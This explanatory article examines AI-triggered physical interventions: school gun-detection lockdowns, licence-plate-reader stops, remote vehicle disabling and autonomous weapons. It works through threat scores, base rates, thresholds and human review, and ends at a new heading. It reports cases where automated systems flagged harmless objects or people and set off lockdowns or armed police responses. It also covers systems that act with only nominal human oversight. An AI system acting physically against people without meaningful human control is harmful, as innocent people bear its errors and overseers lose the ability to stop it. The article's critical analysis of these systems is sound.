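# Automated physical intervention by AI systems: lockdowns, vehicle disabling, drones and the question of responsibility

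## What automated physical intervention is and how it works

Automated physical intervention is an act that physically restrains, excludes, stops or harms people based on a machine's judgment, whether or not a person approves it. For example, camera software classifies an object in a student's hands as a rifle, and the school's doors lock. A roadside camera matches a number plate to a hotlist (a police list of wanted plates), and officers stop the car. A lender's system records a missed payment, and the borrower's car will not start. In war, a drone's onboard computer selects a vehicle, and the drone dives at it.

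Much of the civilian evidence comes from American schools, because many districts have bought software that searches camera footage for guns. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) estimates, from limited data, that hundreds of school buildings have some such system.

### One alarm from start to finish

The following case is invented, though vendors already sell every part of it.

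At 10:14 a student walks down a school corridor with a folded camera tripod against his shoulder. Software searches the ceiling camera's video frame by frame for guns and gives the tripod a threat score of 87 percent, its estimate of how likely the object is to be a gun. The school has set the alert threshold at 80 percent, so the software sends an alert to a reviewer who works for the vendor in a monitoring centre two states away.

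The reviewer cannot question the student or walk down the corridor. In a system like the one described in Omnilert's *Real-Time Human Verification for Emerging Security Threats*, a product page from a Virginia company, she gets a still image, a close-up of the supposed gun, a short clip and a map. With one tap, she can then call the police, lock doors, sound alarms and send out mass notifications. She sees a long dark object at shoulder height and taps.

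The tap sends a command to the building's access-control system, the software that runs its electric locks. The system overrides the normal door timetable and refuses ordinary key cards, but people inside can still get out. Loudspeakers tell classes to hide. At 10:17 a deputy head looks at the live feed, recognises the student and the tripod, and ends the lockdown from her console. The locks return to their timetable at once, but two police officers are already in the building and nobody has told them the lockdown is over. They have the student against a wall when their dispatcher reaches them at 10:21.

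### The six steps, and what can fail at each

The example runs through sensing, scoring, threshold, human check, physical action and cancellation. Each step has its own way of failing.

1. Sensing. The camera or microphone can miss the threat altogether. On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville fired 10 shots in 17 seconds while Omnilert's detection system was active. The company told Undark that he had not brandished the pistol in view of any camera that ran the software.
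2. Scoring. The software can take one object for another. In December 2025 a student at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, dressed as a soldier for a themed day, held his clarinet like a rifle, and software from the company ZeroEyes flagged it as one, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). Igbonoba (2025), in *AI in School Security*, lists a toy gun, a theatre prop sword and a colour guard rifle among the objects behind alerts in one Texas district.
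3. Threshold. Too low a setting buries staff in false alarms, and too high a setting lets real guns through. Even a score of 87 percent does not mean that 87 in 100 such alarms are real, since guns are rare among the things cameras see.
4. Human check. The reviewer can wave through the machine's mistake. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Washington Post that a reviewer who hears that seconds may be critical will lean towards calling the object a weapon. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, defended that leaning: school and police chiefs, he said, want the alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt".
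5. Physical action. The command can reach too far, or arrive late. In the Sheridan School District in Colorado, a gunshot that one building's sensors pick up locks every site in the district, as ASIS International's *A Colorado School District Listens for Lockdowns* reports.
6. Cancellation. Word that the alarm was false can fail to reach the people who are already acting on it, as at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, where police handcuffed a student over a bag of Doritos, the subject of Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*.

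No common standard sets the threshold for starting a lockdown. *Lockdown Procedures and AI*, a guide the security company Ambient.ai updated in August 2026, points out that NFPA 3000, the American fire-protection association's standard for active-shooter programmes, leaves each organisation to decide what score or alert may start a lockdown and who may order one. Two schools with the same cameras and software can therefore respond quite differently to the same object.

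### In, on and out of the loop

People who study these systems classify them by the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without human involvement once someone has switched it on. The scheme became familiar through the debate on weapons, where Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined the three types for robots that use force.

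In the school example, the reviewer is in the loop because nothing locks until she taps. If the school changes one setting so that any score above 80 percent locks the doors immediately, she can only reverse the lockdown, and she is on the loop. If the school also stops paying for the monitoring centre, the doors still lock above 80 percent, but she is out of the loop. The camera and the scoring software are the same in all three cases.

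A person on the loop may have little control. If the locks close in three seconds and the supervisor needs thirty to study the clip, she can undo the lockdown but not prevent it. Human Rights Watch made the same point about weapons and counted a system as fully autonomous when human supervision was too limited to matter. In *The End of the Loop*, a law article on the Pentagon's use of AI, DiNapoli (2026) grants that the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are appealing as a simplified picture of how people relate to automated processes, and remarks that finding our place in or on the loop is reassuring. But the phrases leave out how much time the person has, what she can see, and whether she feels free to refuse.

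Vendors sell the choice between automatic action and human review as a feature. In *AI Gun Detection*, the company ROC offers customers either automated escalation as soon as the software detects a gun or review of each detection by a trained operator first. Bosch's *How AI gun detection can help ensure safety and security* lists both human verification and automatic door locking among the optional integrations. Documentation from Openpath, an access-control system, includes a lockdown among the actions that customers can attach to an event such as a forced door. *Lockdown Procedures and AI* recommends letting the system handle a propped-open door under supervision, but requiring a person's authorisation before a weapon alert locks a whole building. Vendors' brochures describe all the options, so one has to check a school's settings to find out which kind of system it has.

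Weapons work the same way. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts that person in the loop. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons whose operators can override them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive that contains the definition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also requires senior officials to approve a weapon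 even if autonomy is only one of its modes, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal uses. By contrast, the school security consultant Ken Trump told Igbonoba that the school safety market is largely unregulated.

### Coercion, killing and ordinary safety machinery

A coercive use confines, stops, searches or subdues people without intent to kill them, for example by locking a building, immobilising a car or sending an unarmed drone after a suspect. A lethal use is intended to kill. The distinction depends on intent because coercive uses can also cause deaths. A false gun alarm can send armed officers into a building where they expect a shooter, and a car that loses power on a motorway can be hit from behind.

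The distinction matters for the law. Human Rights Watch separates international humanitarian law, which governs force in armed conflict, from the human rights law that governs policing in peacetime, and argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to comply with either. The Pentagon directive instead covers only lethal or non-lethal force applied by weapon systems, and excludes unarmed platforms. It would therefore not cover an automatic door lock, even on a military base.

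Some devices don't fit neatly into one category. Von Quednow (2026), in *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting*, describes drones for schools that launch by remote control, can break through windows and help clear classrooms. They are meant to stop a gunman, and how much force they use depends on what they carry and what their pilots do.

Ordinary safety automation is different, though it works in a similar way. A car with automatic emergency braking senses an obstacle, estimates the risk of a collision, compares it with a threshold and brakes without asking the driver. This is about as little human involvement as an automated system can have. But the system measures distance and speed, not whether anyone is dangerous, wanted or behind on a loan, and it acts for the benefit of the people it stops. If a company instead cuts a car's power by remote command because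 the police have reported it stolen, the physical effect is similar but the act is coercive.

Fire alarms and lockdown systems sometimes control the same doors. Many electric locks release when a fire alarm sounds so that people can escape, while a lockdown is meant to keep an attacker out. *Lockdown Procedures and AI* advises designers to work out in advance how the two systems will interact.

### Four kinds of intervention compared

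The table gives the usual arrangement for each kind of act. Particular products and agencies depart from it.

| Act | What triggers it | Who normally approves it | How fast it happens | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building lockdown | A gun or gunshot alert, a panic button, a staff member's report | School or security staff, or the vendor's reviewer | Seconds after the command | The locks, yes, by console or key card; a police search or an arrest, no |
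| Vehicle disabling | A missed payment, a theft report, a hotlist match | The lender, or police working with the company that controls the remote link | Seconds after the signal arrives, or at the next attempt to start the car | Usually, by a second command; a crash or a missed journey, no |
| Drone dispatch | An emergency call, a gunshot or gun alert | A dispatcher or remote pilot | Seconds to launch, then the flight time | A pilot can recall it until it touches someone |
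| Weapon release | A target that an operator or the weapon's own software has selected | An operator or commander; nobody after activation, if the weapon is autonomous | From under a second for close defence to hours for a drone that waits over an area | Only before impact, and only if the weapon can still receive an order to abort |

The main argument for removing the person from the decision is speed, and the main reason to think this tolerable is that the action can be reversed. Locking doors is both fast and reversible, which explains why schools find automatic locking more tempting than automatic force. But the same alert usually also summons armed police, and an operator at a console cannot undo what they do in the first few minutes.

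Militaries have accepted speed as a reason for automation, within limits. The Department of Defense does not require senior review for certain supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed vessels against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to handle one by one. This exemption covers only weapons that select "materiel targets", meaning objects such as incoming missiles, and not people.

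### Who takes the last step now

In most publicly documented civilian incidents, a person decided whether to act on the AI system's score. Fully automated intervention exists mostly as a product setting or a proposal.

ZeroEyes says that trained employees review its alerts before sending them, so in the Oviedo case one of them presumably mistook the clarinet for a rifle. It is less clear whether a person or the software then started the lockdown. In the headline of WKMG's *Student holding instrument like a gun prompts automated system* (2025), the automated system issues the Code Red, the school's lockdown order, but in the story officials describe an alert that "resulted in" one. The roles are clearer in Glassboro, New Jersey, where, according to Fox News, analysts first confirm the gun, an alert then reaches staff and police within three to five seconds, and the buildings lock automatically.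 Cobalt AI's *Gun Detection* describes the same sequence. In other districts, people also decide how to respond to an alert. In CBS News' *27J Schools incorporate AI system to detect guns*, a Colorado security director says of that response that "people are still making the decisions".

The documented exceptions mainly involve gunshot sensors. Sheridan installed such a system in 2020. When it detects a shot, it starts the lockdown, plays a recorded message inside the buildings and warns people outside, all in about three seconds and without anyone's approval. ASIS International says that arriving officers can override the lockdown with special key cards, and that students learn to open the door only to police. At Phoenix Academy in High Point, North Carolina, the same brand of sensor places an incident in the emergency dispatch queue and requests officers "without requiring human intervention",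 according to Police Magazine.

It makes sense that automation went furthest with gunshot detection. A gunshot sensor detects something that has already happened, so a false alarm is less likely than with software that tries to identify an object in someone's hand, and the harm from each second of delay is more obvious. False alarms can still happen, though. *Shooter detection part 1*, in Security Journal Americas, cites a news report of a school where a frisbee hit a sound-only sensor. The system reported gunfire, and police arrived prepared for an active shooter.

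## Threat scores, thresholds and false alarms

In the invented school, the tripod's score of 87 percent was not the chance that the student had a gun. To work that out, the deputy head would need to know how often the software is right when it gives such a score, and how many of the objects it examines are guns. What the software is judging also matters, because gun detectors, plate readers and drunk-driving sensors go wrong in different ways.

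### What the software judges

Gun detection software learns patterns from pictures of guns and scores each new image by how well it fits them. An umbrella could score 90 percent and a handgun partly hidden by clothing only 60, Riedman writes in *I study school shootings*, a 2024 opinion piece for CNN. He describes a false alarm at Brazoswood High School in Clute, Texas, where the software mistook a shadow on a drainage ditch for a gun because it lined up with a person walking. The alarm put the school into lockdown and sent police racing there. Omnilert warns customers that a camera mounted too high, or covering too wide a scene, may supply too few pixels for a reliable result.

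Plate readers match an identifier against a hotlist, so both the reading and the list have to be right. Software can take a 0 for an O or a 7 for a 2. It can also read a plate correctly and match it to an entry that is out of date or mistyped. In June 2026 police in Plymouth, Minnesota, surrounded the motoring journalist Joel Feder and his wife in a car park. The camera had correctly read the plate on the Range Rover he was reviewing, 34 10 DTM, but police in Los Angeles County had listed a stolen plate as 34 DTM. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a spokesman for Flock Safety, the leading American supplier of plate readers, as saying that police want alerts even on partial matches.

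NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by the US road safety agency, distinguishes two ways to detect drunk drivers. Breath and touch sensors measure alcohol, and their errors matter most close to the legal limit. Camera systems infer impairment from indirect signs such as eye glances, facial features and swerving. Tired or ill drivers can show the same signs, and most existing camera systems are meant to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden sickness. Two reviews that NHTSA published in 2024 found no product on sale that detects a driver's alcohol impairment both accurately and without the driver having to do anything.

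A rating of how dangerous a person is predicts something that has not happened. Some American courts use such scores to help decide whom to hold before trial. Developers build them from records of arrests and missed hearings, so the scores partly reflect where the police patrol. The mistakes are also hard to find. An officer can open a bag and see whether it holds a gun, but if a judge detains someone with a high score, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime.

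### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its scores match how often the threats are real. For example, about 90 in 100 of the objects it scores at 90 percent should be guns. Testers can check this by counting the guns among objects that scored about 90 percent. Neural networks, which most image recognition software uses, often fail this test because their scores are too high.

A system calibrated in the laboratory can lose its calibration in a school. Suppose a vendor tests its gun-detection software on pictures of which half show guns, and finds that 90 percent of the objects scoring 90 are guns. Because half the pictures show guns, this means a gun is nine times as likely as a harmless object to get that score. If only one object in 10,000 in a school corridor is a gun, the odds that an object scoring 90 is a gun are 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09 percent. Recalibrating on the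 school's own footage is difficult because it contains almost no real guns.

Flock's software gives a confidence score to each character it reads on a plate. The company's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Feder in The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop* that if the software is 99 percent confident of four characters in a five-character plate but only 80 percent confident of the last, Flock sends no alert. When Feder asked where the cut-off lies, Langley replied that the number itself did not matter as much. These scores measure confidence in the reading, not whether the car is stolen, so a cut-off of this kind could not have helped Feder.

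### The share of alarms that are real

Three quantities determine the positive predictive value, the share of alarms raised by real threats. The base rate, b, is the share of real threats among everything the system examines. The sensitivity, s, is the share of real threats that raise an alarm. The false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm.

Out of N cases, b × N are real threats, and s × b × N of them raise an alarm. The other (1 − b) × N cases are harmless, and f × (1 − b) × N of those raise an alarm too. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms cancels N and gives:

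positive predictive value = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

When threats are rare, 1 − b is close to 1, so the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on how the false positive rate f compares with the base rate b. Even a detector that never misses a threat needs a false positive rate about as low as the base rate for half of its alarms to be real.

NHTSA's report supplies figures for a worked example. Congress has ordered the agency to require technology in new cars that detects impaired drivers and stops or limits the car, and the report explains why no such rule exists yet. It cites 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States, and an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. It then considers a detector that is 99.9 percent accurate. If that means that the detector is right about 99.9 percent of impaired drivers and 99.9 percent of sober ones,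 and each episode counts as one trip, a year looks like this:

| | Trips | Car restricted | Car allowed to drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired driver | 127 million | 126.9 million | 0.1 million |
| Sober driver | 226.9 billion | 226.9 million | 226.6 billion |

Cars would wrongly restrict sober drivers about 227 million times. Only 126.9 million of the 353.7 million restrictions, or 36 percent, would be correct, because so few trips involve an impaired driver, about one in 1,800. A sober person who makes 1,000 trips a year could expect the car to block or limit one of them.

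NHTSA's own estimate is much lower. It writes that 99.9 percent accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, including missed drunk drivers. The agency does not show its calculation, so the reason for the difference is unclear. It may have assumed that a sensor would hardly ever mistake a driver who has drunk nothing for one over the limit, which would confine the errors to trips after a drink or two. Or it may have had a better detector in mind, since one wrong trip in 10,000, rather than one in 1,000, would produce about 23 million errors. The agency knows of no technology that is claimed to come close to 99.9 percent accuracy.

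The 36 percent figure also depends on an uncertain base rate. If impaired trips were ten times as common as estimated, about 85 percent of the same detector's restrictions would be correct.

### How likely is likely enough

Whether 36 percent is good enough depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a threat is real. Acting on a real threat prevents a harm of size C2. Acting on a false one causes a harm of size C1. The expected gain from acting is p × C2 − (1 − p) × C1, which is above zero only if:

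p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a needless intervention and a missed threat would do equal harm, the system should intervene when the probability of a real threat is above 50 percent. The threshold can be far lower if a needless intervention does little damage and a timely one prevents a lot.

NHTSA estimates that deaths in alcohol-related crashes cost society about $165 billion in 2023, or roughly $1,300 for each of the 127 million episodes of impaired driving. If 36 percent of restrictions are correct, restricting cars would be worthwhile as long as a wrongful restriction costs less than about $730 on average, even though most restrictions would be mistakes. A wrongful restriction would cost far less than that for a driver who has to wait ten minutes and try again, but it could cost far more for a parent taking a child to hospital. This rough estimate excludes injuries and assumes that every correct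 restriction keeps a drunk driver off the road.

Locking the doors and sending armed officers need different thresholds. The numbers in this example are invented. The unit of harm is one needless ten-minute lockdown, so C1 for locking the doors is 1. Suppose a lockdown prevents 99 units of harm on average when there really is a gun, given that most people who bring a gun to school never fire it. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 percent. Armed officers who expect a shooter might prevent 300 units when the gun is real. When it is not, they may point their weapons at a child or even shoot one, so their C1 is set at 100. Their threshold is 100 / (100 + 300), or 25 percent. If an alert has a 5 percent chance of being real, the school should lock the doors and have someone look at the video, but not yet send in armed officers.

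The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) reviews 27 cases since 2018 in which plate readers contributed to police mistakes. In nearly two-thirds of them, officers pointed guns at innocent people before realising the error. The institute is a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers.

Even for a school shooting, C2 is limited, because it counts only the harm that this response prevents, compared with what would have happened without it. It therefore doesn't justify sending police to every doubtful alert. Police will come anyway once someone hears a shot and calls, so the alert brings them minutes earlier at most. Those minutes may not help. For example, the gunman at Antioch High School had finished shooting within 17 seconds. An early alert is more useful for locking doors, which takes only seconds.

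A console that locks the doors and calls the police with the same tap applies a single threshold to both actions. That makes sense only if the ratio between the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a missed threat is the same for each.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed guns

Riedman's umbrella and half-hidden handgun show why a school cannot avoid both missed weapons and false alarms by adjusting the threshold. At 95, neither object raises an alarm, and at 55, both do. No setting catches the gun but ignores the umbrella. In *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026), Ken Trump says that schools face the same trade-off when they turn down the sensitivity of AI weapons scanners.

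Suppose that over several years a district's cameras examine a million objects in people's hands, and ten of them are guns. The table gives invented results for three settings of the same software.

| Threshold | Guns detected | Guns missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 9 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.4 percent |
| 80 percent | 7 | 3 | 200 | 3.4 percent |
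| 95 percent | 4 | 6 | 20 | 17 percent |

With the harms assumed above, 80 is the best of these settings for locking doors. Lowering the threshold from 95 to 80 catches three more guns but adds 180 false alarms. About 1.6 percent of the additional alarms are real, which is above the 1 percent that a lockdown requires. Lowering it again to 60 catches two more guns but adds 1,800 false alarms, and only 0.1 percent of the additional alarms are real. None of these settings justifies sending armed officers, which requires a 25 percent chance that an alarm is real. Even at 95, the average alarm has a 17 percent chance of being real.

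Moving the threshold only trades false alarms for missed threats, or the reverse. Reducing both takes a better detector or a better view of the object. Omnilert recommends checking and tuning the cameras. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, which uses walk-through scanners, students hold their Chromebooks above their heads so that staff can see what set off the alarm.

### What tests of gun detectors have found

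Schools have little data for filling in such a table for a real product. In 2026 Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapons detection works, in schools or elsewhere. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told the magazine that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they perform in the real world. In 2024 a Brazilian team went through about 10,500 papers and identified only 13 on computer vision for detecting weapons in schools and other public spaces.

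Vendors publish successes without the numbers needed to judge them. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but that figure doesn't show how many guns the company's cameras missed or how many false alarms its staff had to reject.

Outside testing does not help much if the vendor controls it. The security research firm IPVM obtained emails about a test of Evolv's walk-through scanners, which screen people for concealed weapons. Evolv had promoted the results as fully independent third-party validation, but its executives had influenced the test criteria, edited drafts and asked the testers to remove certain results. The unredacted report gave a detection rate of 92 percent for very small pistols. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement that barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products.

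A public benchmark may eventually help. *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, specifies a test for AI systems that detect public safety events in images. The test will grade them with a weighted detection cost function. Usually, the tester assigns one weight to misses and another to false alarms, then multiplies each by how often that error happens, so the weights matter as much as the error rates.

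### What police records show about plate readers

The evidence on plate readers is better, because some police forces have compared alerts with what officers found. The police department in Roseville, California, counted 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 for stolen cars and cars linked to felonies. The software had misread the plate in 1,011 of them, or 71 percent, and the other 416 were correct. Officers have to check each plate before they stop a car, and the department reports that none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

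The 71 percent is the share of alerts that were false, not the share of plates the cameras misread. It works out to about 2.4 false alerts for each correct one. If one passing car in 10,000 was really wanted and the cameras caught them all, false alerts on only about one in 4,100 ordinary cars would produce that ratio. The number of wanted cars is an assumption, but the mechanism is the same as with drunk drivers. Errors also repeat. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* reports that the system misread one resident's plate over and over, and officers learned to ignore it. Flock blamed older hardware, cameras placed higher and farther from the cars than it recommends, and the city's choice to photograph only the backs of vehicles.

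In Los Angeles the problem was the hotlist. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025, when the department's cameras made 210.6 million reads. The office examined alerts from the in-car cameras, which Axon supplies. These cameras issued 50,183 alerts for 5,911 different plates. In 161 cases officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but the car was not stolen. Over the same two months the alerts led officers to recover 337 stolen cars.

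The records are too poor to show that a third of the alerts were false. Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by a public relations firm, reaches that conclusion by adding those two figures. Officers choose one outcome from a menu, and if they choose nothing, the software records "no action taken", the entry for 4,575 alerts. Several patrol cars at one scene often logged different outcomes, and the published categories add up to more than 5,911. The inspector general warns that the data are not a complete or accurate measure. The review also doesn't show that all 161 drivers were stopped, although 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reported that they were. The department attributed the errors to other police forces and owners who were slow to clear recovered cars from the lists.

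The Institute for Justice, citing reports from the village of Oak Park, Illinois, says that in a typical period at least a third of the drivers stopped there after a Flock alert were released because of data problems. In the 27 cases the institute collected itself, machine errors caused about a third, and people who entered wrong information or misread the system's results caused the rest.

### Where Flock's accuracy figures come from

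Flock has claimed accuracy of 93 to 99 percent at various times, according to Jalopnik. The 99 percent figure comes from Feder's interview with Langley, in which Feder attributed a "99% success rate" to Flock's communications chief and website. Langley did not say what the figure measures, but said it is not the false positive rate, which he said is what people should worry about. The 93 percent figure is a claim that the cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates. The Institute for Justice cites it without saying where Flock made it, and Red Banyan traces it to a court case.

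Red Banyan also cites Flock's published figures, which say that its cameras detect over 98 percent of passing plates, read over 96 percent of characters correctly and identify the correct state over 97 percent of the time. Flock has not published how it measured these rates, though it advises buyers to ask vendors how they measure their capture and character-reading rates in different conditions.

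The 93 and 99 percent figures could both be right if the first is for whole plates and the second for single characters. If software reads each character correctly 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it reads all seven characters of a plate correctly 0.99^7, or 93 percent, of the time. But with Flock's published 96 percent per character, the same calculation gives only 75 percent, and Red Banyan notes that the company has not publicly reconciled its figures.

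Flock also makes claims about the accuracy of its alerts, which is closer to what a driver needs to know. Its website says that users flag nine in a million alerts as inaccurate. Security Management could not verify that figure for its article *Clocking Flock*. Langley told The Drive that officers question fewer than one in a million. Both numbers depend on officers reporting mistakes, and an officer who sees that an alert is wrong and drives on may report nothing. At nine per million, it would take about 112 million alerts to produce the 1,011 misreads that Roseville found among 1,427 alerts.

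None of these figures includes wanted cars that the cameras missed. Jalopnik reports that Roseville's cameras also failed to alert police to wanted vehicles, but the number cannot be found from an alert log because a missed car leaves no entry. Measuring misses would require driving cars with known plates past a camera and counting how many it reads correctly. IPVM has tested Flock's major competitors, but says that Flock has repeatedly blocked it from buying a camera.

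## What the human reviewer adds

Vendors mainly try to prevent false alarms from causing harm by having a person review each alert before anyone acts on it. How much this helps depends on what the reviewer sees, how long they have, and whether they make the same mistakes as the software.

### Inside a monitoring centre

At ZeroEyes, the screens stay blank until the software detects something, according to a company press release about a Florida school district. A picture then appears with a green box around the supposed gun. The operator enlarges it in less than a second and either presses a "dispatch" button or marks the alert as a false positive, according to the company's website. Pressing "dispatch" alerts school staff and police, and the centre's staff start phoning the school and the emergency services. The operators are military veterans and former police officers.

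The company advertises a time of three to five seconds but applies it to different intervals. In the press release, the interval runs from detection to the alert reaching police and staff. On the website, it runs from verification to notification. In a fact sheet from ZeroEyes (2026), it is the time for verification itself. If the press release is right, the operator decides in less than five seconds. According to the fact sheet, in that time she checks whether the gun is real, how the person holding it is behaving and who nearby is at risk, and looks at other camera angles "if available".

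Omnilert's customers can have alerts checked by the company's own monitoring staff, the school's security team or another firm. Omnilert's *Verification & Escalation* says that the product always keeps a "human in the loop", but it also says that unverified alerts can go straight to a customer's security centre, in which case any human check is up to the customer.

In Baltimore County, Maryland, Omnilert's staff review alerts first and forward those they cannot rule out. Trained safety staff in the school district then either validate the alert, which means notifying the police, or cancel it. Principals and other staff receive the same notifications, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025).

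### What the filtering figures show

The best figures on human review come from Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigated the Baltimore County system after the handcuffing at Kenwood High School. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required police notification. If both percentages hold for the whole period, then out of every 100,000 flagged objects, 4,000 reached the district and fewer than 40 required police notification.

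The 96 percent is not the software's error rate, because it includes correct detections of real guns. Omnilert's *Experts Share the Value of AI Security Technology*, which recounts a radio interview with the inspector general, lists some of what reviewers dismissed: police officers, cadets in a military training programme, stage props and students playing Senior Assassin, a game in which they hunt each other with water guns. The software correctly detects a police officer's pistol as a gun, and the reviewer knows that the officer is allowed to carry it.

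Matthews points out that some of the forwarded alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The second figure therefore does not mean that 99 percent of these alerts were mistakes, contrary to what the students suing over the Kenwood incident allege.

The inspector general gives percentages without totals, but the totals can be roughly estimated. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, a lawyer for the students said the county has 12 false positives a day. If he was counting alerts that reached the district, there would be about 8,800 in two years, which fits the "thousands" reported by The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. The software would then be flagging about 300 objects a day on the district's 9,500 cameras, and Omnilert's staff would be discarding 288 of them. If he was counting flags before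 review, only about 350 alerts would have reached the district in two years, too few to match The Banner's report.

So the vendor's reviewers save the district a lot of work, but fewer than one in 100 of the alerts they pass on is serious. With the invented harms in the previous section, locking the doors required a 1 percent chance that the threat was real, and sending armed officers required 25 percent. The average alert that passed Omnilert's review did not meet even the lower threshold, and the district's staff did the rest of the sorting.

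The figures leave out guns that reviewers wrongly dismissed and guns that the software never flagged. A reviewer who marked every flagged object as a false positive would have a filtering rate of 100 percent. A high rate is therefore a sign of good review only if someone has also checked the dismissed objects for guns.

A ZeroEyes executive told KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, that the company had sent about 4,000 alerts to clients nationwide in 2026, and that more than 160 of them, or about 4 percent, had led police to apprehend someone. These alerts had already passed human review, so this figure cannot be compared with the 4 percent of flagged objects that Omnilert's staff forwarded.

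It also does not give the share of ZeroEyes alerts that were real. An armed person may leave before police arrive, so a correct alert can lead to no apprehension. Some alerts were not about real guns. The Las Vegas school in KTNV's story hears about things that are "somewhat suspicious", and a ZeroEyes press release (2026) describes an alert about a student with a plastic water gun, which the school prohibits. Police can also apprehend someone over a harmless object, and KTNV notes that an apprehension does not necessarily mean an arrest. Calculating the positive predictive value would require knowing what the object was in each of the 4,000 cases.

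A school pilot described in Midches' *IVA Pro in Action*, a recap of a 2025 industry talk, comes closer to a proper test. People walked past the cameras about 92,000 times. The cameras sent about 270 detections to a second check, which appears to have been automated and rejected all but six. Five of those were test weapons, and one was a false alarm caused by an object that was hard to tell from a gun. The recap does not give the number of test weapons carried past the cameras, so the share the system caught is unknown.

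### Why a second look helps less than it seems

Omnilert justifies human review by saying that computers make mistakes, "but not the same mistakes a human makes". If that were entirely true, the reviewer's errors would be independent of the software's, and review would be extremely effective.

If the software raises F false alarms, F × r remain after review, where r is the chance that the reviewer accepts a picture that has already fooled the software. Testing the reviewer on ordinary pictures gives a good estimate of r only if the reviewer's errors are independent of the software's. If the two tend to fail on the same pictures, r is higher than the test suggests.

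In the district from the previous section, the software caught seven of ten guns and raised 200 false alarms at a threshold of 80 percent. Suppose that a reviewer, tested on ordinary school pictures of harmless objects, mistakes one in 20 for a gun. If her errors are independent of the software's, she passes on 10 of the 200 false alarms. If she also recognises all seven guns, 7 of the 17 alerts she passes on are real, or 41 percent.

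But the software has already picked out the pictures that look most like guns. Suppose that 120 of the 200 show something that resembles a gun from that angle, such as a tripod at shoulder height, and that she accepts half of these. The other 80 are shadows and glare, and she accepts one in 20. She then passes on 60 + 4 = 64 false alarms, so r is 32 percent instead of 5 percent.

| | Guns passed on | False alarms passed on | Share of alerts that are real |
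|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 7 | 200 | 3.4 percent |
| With a reviewer whose errors are independent | 7 | 10 | 41 percent |
| With a reviewer whose errors are correlated | 7 | 64 | 10 percent |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases and removes most of the false alarms in each. But her confirmation would meet the 25 percent threshold for sending armed officers only if the errors were independent.

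The reviewer sees only the pictures that trigger an alarm, so she can reduce false alarms but cannot find the three guns that the software missed. If she mistakenly rejects one of the other seven, the school catches six guns instead of seven.

In Baltimore County r was only about 4 percent on average, since nearly everything the software flagged was harmless and Omnilert's staff forwarded 4 percent of it. This low average doesn't show that the reviewers' errors are independent of the software's, because it includes easy rejections, such as uniformed police officers, and the difficult pictures are the ones that lead to a police response. The software gave the Kenwood image a 90 percent probability of showing a gun, and Omnilert's reviewer made the same mistake and passed it on. According to The Banner, a company spokesperson said that the lighting and other problems with the image had made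 the bag look like a gun.

Ron Self of CENTEGIX, which sells alarm badges to schools, was more optimistic in SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*: "A human operator never gets fooled by context." The clarinet lockdown in Oviedo is a counterexample, since the context was misleading when a student in military dress held something like a rifle.

But people who see the same picture don't all make the same mistake. The district's safety staff and a police representative cancelled the Kenwood alert within two minutes. They may have had more time, known the school better or felt freer to say no. Any of these would lower r without improving the picture.

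### What experiments on automation bias have found

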